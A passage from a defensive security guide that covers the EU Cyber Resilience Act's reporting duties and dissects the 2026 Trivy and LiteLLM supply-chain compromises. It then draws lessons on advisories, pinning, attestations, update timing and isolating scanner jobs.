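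Companies that sell software in the EU must by law carry out parts of this process. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software, wherever the manufacturer is based. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, as do open-source stewards, which are foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use. Volunteers who publish a package without making money from it aren't manufacturers.

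The shop only uses its support agent, so the Act doesn't treat the shop as a manufacturer. If it packaged the agent and sold it to other shops, it would become one. A service that runs entirely on the seller's servers is generally outside the Act, but the seller's servers are covered if a product that customers install can't function without them.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has to:

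1. send an early warning within 24 hours;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

The reports go to the responsible national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the notification. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so scanning weekly doesn't in itself breach them. But a manufacturer can hardly write a useful warning in 24 hours if it first has to find out which of its products contain the library.

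The other main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM, fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and provide free security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They don't have to publish the SBOM, but authorities can ask for it. Fines for breaking the main obligations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

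The Act requires an SBOM to cover only top-level dependencies, whereas CISA's guidance includes indirect ones at any depth. In the example, a minimum SBOM under the Act would list the gateway but not the HTTP library inside it. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the SBOM rule and still be unable to match the advisory that led to this finding.

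## Attacks through the scanner and the package update

A team that upgrades a library trusts that the new release is the one its maintainers meant to publish, and that the scanner that reported the flaw is safe to run. In March 2026, attackers compromised the Trivy scanner to steal keys, then used one to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM, the gateway in the support agent. In October, LiteLLM's own release system published a third malicious release.

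OpenSourceMalware's retrospective *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) notes that the March attacks needed no new technique. The attackers chose security tools because companies trust them and run them on build servers with wide permissions.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, February to March 2026

On 27 February, an automated GitHub account called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured build workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a service account's access token, according to OpenSourceMalware. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Some tokens stayed valid, and attackers still had access 20 days after the theft. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* also describes the replacement as incomplete. Nobody has confirmed that TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the March attacks, also ran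 the bot.

On 19 March, TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4. It also attacked the many projects that run Trivy through GitHub Actions, which are ready-made build steps that a project usually refers to by a version tag. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags of one such step, trivy-action, and all seven tags of another, setup-trivy, to malicious code. Projects that ran these steps from the moved tags that evening therefore ran the malicious code, even if they had not changed the tag they used.

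On 22 March, two malicious Trivy images appeared on Docker Hub with no matching release on GitHub, as a post on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) pointed out. Aqua's advisory for the whole incident, CVE-2026-33634, gives these exposure times, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* reproduces:

| Component | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 | about 3 hours |
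| setup-trivy tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 | about 4 hours |
| trivy-action tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 | about 12 hours |
| Docker images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 | about 10 hours |

The malicious code searched build servers for cloud keys, SSH keys and publishing tokens. According to Pluto Security, it ran before the real scan, so the build finished as usual.

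One of those build servers belonged to LiteLLM. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows from the server's scan script that it installed the newest Trivy every time, without a pinned version or a checksum. The server also held the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used that token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the gateway, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM.

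LiteLLM presents the link to Trivy as its understanding, not as proven. The link is well supported, because the Python community's advisory, PYSEC-2026-2, also attributes the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy. The sources disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but OpenSourceMalware says PyPI quarantined them at about 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* also gives about three hours. A team searching its logs should use the longer window, because checking two extra hours takes little work.

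The attackers also used other stolen tokens. A worm spread through npm using tokens from builds that had run Trivy, and OpenSourceMalware counts 141 malicious artifacts that it published across more than 66 packages. On 27 March, the attackers published two malicious releases of the Python package telnyx, most likely with a token stolen through LiteLLM.

### How many organizations the March attack affected

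The best-known estimates of how many organizations the March LiteLLM attack exposed appeared in August. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that close to 2,500 organizations were exposed.

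Hudson Rock's figure counts companies connected with the stolen data, whether or not they installed a malicious release. A company's domain could be in the archive because a contractor's laptop held a password for one of its systems. The archive may also be missing some of what the attackers took. CloudSEK's similar number is weak confirmation if it comes from the same archive.

Download counts are even less helpful. Snyk reports 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day, or about 425,000 in three hours if they were evenly spread. But the count includes downloads of older, pinned versions, and a busy build server can download the same package hundreds of times.

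### LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026

The October attack also began with a credential that its owner knew was exposed. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's final account of the attack, reports that on 27 May somebody committed a configuration file containing a master key to a public repository. The key was for one of LiteLLM's internal systems. The company soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

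The internal system ran AI agents that proposed code changes on GitHub, using a token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. On 10 October, the attacker used the leaked master key to get into the system and stole the token. The agents only needed a token from an account that could propose changes, which would have been much less useful to the attacker.

As an owner, the attacker could run build workflows that collected more secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found these workflows independently, and the date matches LiteLLM's account.

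Normally, one engineer started a LiteLLM release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, had to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers do this, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that an owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway, so relaxing it probably only made the attack harder to notice.

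Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. The Docker images were available for 50 minutes longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. The affected image tags included "latest" and "main-stable", so a server that restarted its container in that period could have received the malware without anyone choosing to upgrade.

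Like the second March release, this one ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it also installed a background program that contacted the attacker every hour for more code. Installing a clean version over it may therefore not be enough. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) advises deleting the malicious files first, then reinstalling version 1.106.2 and replacing every secret the machine could reach.

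Some news reports still give an outdated cause. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the intruder had entered through a recently patched vulnerability. The account of 23 October gave the leaked key as the cause instead, and LiteLLM (2026) has since marked its early posts as partly inaccurate. The company is confident about the sequence of events, but it is only inferring that the attacker's reason for using several accounts was to avoid conspicuous log entries.

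### What five checks would have shown

None of the usual checks would have reported the stolen tokens or the leaked master key, because no component had changed at that point. Only access logs or a test of whether the old credentials still worked could have revealed the problem. The results differ for the malicious releases.

| Check | Trivy, 19 March | LiteLLM, 24 March | LiteLLM, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
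| Advisory scan | No match for about two days or more | No match for over five hours | Probably no match before PyPI removed it |
| Existing lockfile | Rarely covers the scanner | Keeps the older version | Keeps the older version |
| Pinned digest or commit | Keeps the older scanner | Keeps the older image | Keeps the older image |
| SBOM | Lists the scanner only if it covers build tools | Lists the bad version afterwards | Lists the bad version afterwards |
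| Publisher's attestation | Probably valid for 0.69.4 | Missing | Probably valid |

**Advisories came too late to prevent installation.** GitLab's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026) is dated 21 March, two days after the malicious Trivy release. Aqua had published its own advisory by 23 March, but GitHub's central database added it only on 24 March at 17:53 UTC, according to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026). By then the attackers had already used the stolen token against LiteLLM. PYSEC-2026-2 came out sooner, at 16:15 the same day, according to Openwall (2026), but LiteLLM says that it and PyPI had deleted both releases by 16:00. In October, Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41 UTC, 18 minutes after PyPI froze the release but 39 minutes before the last Docker image was gone.

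A lockfile or pinned digest works immediately if it was created before the attack and the build uses it. A lockfile regenerated at noon on 21 October would have recorded 1.107.0 with a correct checksum, and every later build would have requested that malicious version. Pinning a GitHub Action gives this protection only if the pin is a full commit hash, because the attackers moved the version tags.

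### A valid signature on a malicious release

In March, the attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. The packages passed pip's hash check, which only confirmed that the download matched the file on PyPI. A rule requiring an attestation from LiteLLM's build system would have rejected them, but LiteLLM didn't yet provide attestations. After the attack, LiteLLM (2026) promised build provenance, signed records that would let users check that a release came from the company.

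In October, the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious package, according to LiteLLM. A signature ties a file to a key or a build system, so an attacker who controls the build system can produce a valid one. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its images without a stored key, so there is no long-term signing key to steal, but an attacker who can start the official release job would still get a valid signature.

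A more detailed attestation that recorded the repository from which the pipeline took its code could have helped, because a policy that accepted only LiteLLM's usual repository would then have refused the release. Singh found another discrepancy by comparing the package with the public source code. The tag for 1.107.0 pointed to a commit with the version number 1.108.0, and no public commit contained the malicious files.

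Such a comparison is hard to automate strictly because LiteLLM's clean releases also differed from the public source in four small configuration files. A check that blocked every difference would have blocked those releases too, and engineers would soon have turned it off. Flagging only new executable files and changed build instructions would probably be easier to tolerate, and would have caught this release.

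### Finding the affected systems

Once the version number is public, an accurate SBOM saves hours. Suppose the shop learns about the October attack at 14:00 UTC. If it has an SBOM for every running image, a search for `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0` takes seconds and returns a list of image digests. The deployment records show which servers ran those images. The engineers can then isolate those servers and start replacing keys, instead of logging in to each machine to check for the package.

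The search should include indirect dependencies and developers' computers. An SBOM of the production images would not have listed the copy that a code editor's MCP server fetched in March.

For Trivy, the shop also needs a record of its build tools. Recording only the version tag of trivy-action would be ambiguous, because the same tag pointed to clean code in the morning and malicious code in the evening. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33634* therefore tells people who used tags to examine their build logs from 19 and 20 March. If the shop stores the commit hash and time of each scan, it can check directly whether it ran the malicious code. Build servers are often deleted minutes after a job, so the shop has to keep these records elsewhere.

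After finding a match, the shop also has to replace its keys. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) tells organizations that ran an affected version to treat every secret accessible from the environment where it ran as exposed.

### The case for patching quickly

Six days before the malicious October release, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) relayed advice to LiteLLM's users to patch immediately. Users who patched that day got a clean version, but those who waited and installed the newest release around noon UTC on 21 October got malware.

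The advice was still sound. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported a flaw in LiteLLM that let strangers open a session with a made-up token, and confirmed that it was exploitable on hundreds of servers on the internet. The study began with a scan of about 3,000 public LiteLLM servers, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or needed no login. The researchers then used the coding agent Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code and found the session flaw. Upgrading doesn't fix a default key, but it does fix the session flaw, and servers with that flaw stay exposed until their operators upgrade.

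Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, so LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that gives participating teams fixes for the most severe flaws before the public release. But everyone else stays vulnerable for longer without knowing it, and an attacker is more likely to obtain a copy of the private fix as more organizations receive it.

### The case for waiting

The newest release is also the one the fewest people have examined. None of the malicious Trivy and LiteLLM releases was public for more than about ten hours, so a rule refusing releases less than a day old would have blocked them all. Homebrew, a popular package manager, had a bot without such a rule. Robert describes how it proposed the malicious Trivy release at 18:05 UTC on 19 March. The change was live 91 minutes later, and Homebrew had to go back to the previous version.

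Waiting wouldn't have helped with the moved trivy-action tags, because their version numbers were old.

Waiting one day is not always safe either. The March malware contained a bug that kept starting new processes until the computer crashed. Trend Micro thinks that without this bug, the attackers might still have been collecting secrets unnoticed. A waiting period helps only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime; otherwise it just postpones the infection. Security companies do examine new packages, so the shop can reasonably wait while they do.

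### A rule for urgent and routine updates

If both kinds of attack would do about the same damage, waiting is worthwhile when

*chance that the release is malicious and somebody finds out during the wait > chance that an attacker exploits the known flaw during the wait*

Suppose, using invented figures, that one release in 1,000 is malicious and that an attacker has a 1% chance per day of exploiting the flaw in the shop's current version. Waiting a day would prevent at most 0.1 percentage points of risk and add 1 point, so the shop should patch at once. If an update fixes no vulnerability, waiting adds no risk of exploitation, so even a small benefit justifies it.

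| Update | Wait | What to install |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with no security fix | 7 days | The newest version that is old enough |
| Fix for a flaw that strangers probably can't reach | 1 to 3 days | The fixed version that the advisory names |
| Fix for a flaw that attackers exploit or strangers can easily reach | None | The fixed version that the advisory names, after a short isolated test |
| Replacement of a malicious release | None | The last version known to be clean |

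The seven-day wait is a judgement. It is longer than the 2026 incidents required, because better malware may take longer to find. The rule has to cover indirect dependencies too. A package manager that supports a minimum release age can enforce the rule, or the shop can install from its own mirror, which holds back new files.

An attacker will want a malicious release to qualify for the fast lane. Release notes that say "urgent security fix" shouldn't be enough, since the October attacker controlled LiteLLM's GitHub organization and could have written any release notes. The fast lane should require an advisory reviewed by someone outside the project, or an entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. It should also apply only to one exact version, not to "latest".

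The isolated test for urgent fixes can be short. An engineer compares the new package's file list with the previous version's, then runs the new package in a container with fake keys and watches for unexpected connections. The first step would have revealed the October release's new files, which ran when Python started, and the second its attempt to send data to an unfamiliar address. Malware that stays inactive for its first day would pass the second step.

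Sometimes a temporary measure removes the need to choose. If the shop closes the gateway to everything except the support agent, strangers can't reach the session flaw that Shriki reported, and the upgrade can wait another day.

### Running the scanner safely

The scanner needs to read the finished image and the advisory database. It doesn't need to publish anything, and OpenSourceMalware makes the point that a job scanning for vulnerabilities has no legitimate reason to hold publishing tokens. Had LiteLLM separated the two jobs, the malicious Trivy could have run on its build server without finding the PyPI token. The shop can divide its build as follows:

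| Job | What runs in it | What it can access |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The build system and the packages it installs | The source code, read-only, and temporary storage for the image |
| Scan | Trivy, pinned to a digest | The finished image and the advisories, both read-only |
| Publish | A short upload script | The approved image and a publishing credential that expires within minutes |

Each job needs its own machine or virtual machine, because the Trivy malware searched the memory of other processes on the build server and could find a token there even if it was kept out of the scanner's settings. The publish job should check that the image it uploads has the digest the scan job approved, since a compromised build could otherwise swap the image after the scan.

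**Pinning** applies only to the scanner program, and its advisories should still be updated at least daily. The shop can treat a new Trivy version as a routine update and wait seven days before installing it. The pinned scanner may miss a newly supported package format in the meantime, but that is a minor problem compared with what happened in March.

**Network restrictions** would have stopped much of the theft. If a separate step downloads the advisories, the scan can run without any connection. Blocking only known bad addresses is much weaker. When the same attackers later compromised build steps from the security company Checkmarx, their server's address was new and had a clean reputation. The malware could also fall back on creating a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploading the stolen secrets there, so a job that is allowed to contact GitHub needs a read-only token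 or none.

**Replacing exposed credentials** is finished only when the old ones no longer work. Aqua replaced its credentials in stages and left some valid, and LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked 136 days after the company identified it. The shop can treat each exposed key as a separate finding, with an owner and a deadline measured in hours. The engineer lists every key the compromised machine could read, revokes them together, and then tries each one to confirm that the service refuses it. The engineer also checks the logs from between the exposure and the revocation to see whether anyone else used a key. If someone did, the search has to continue on whatever system that key opened.
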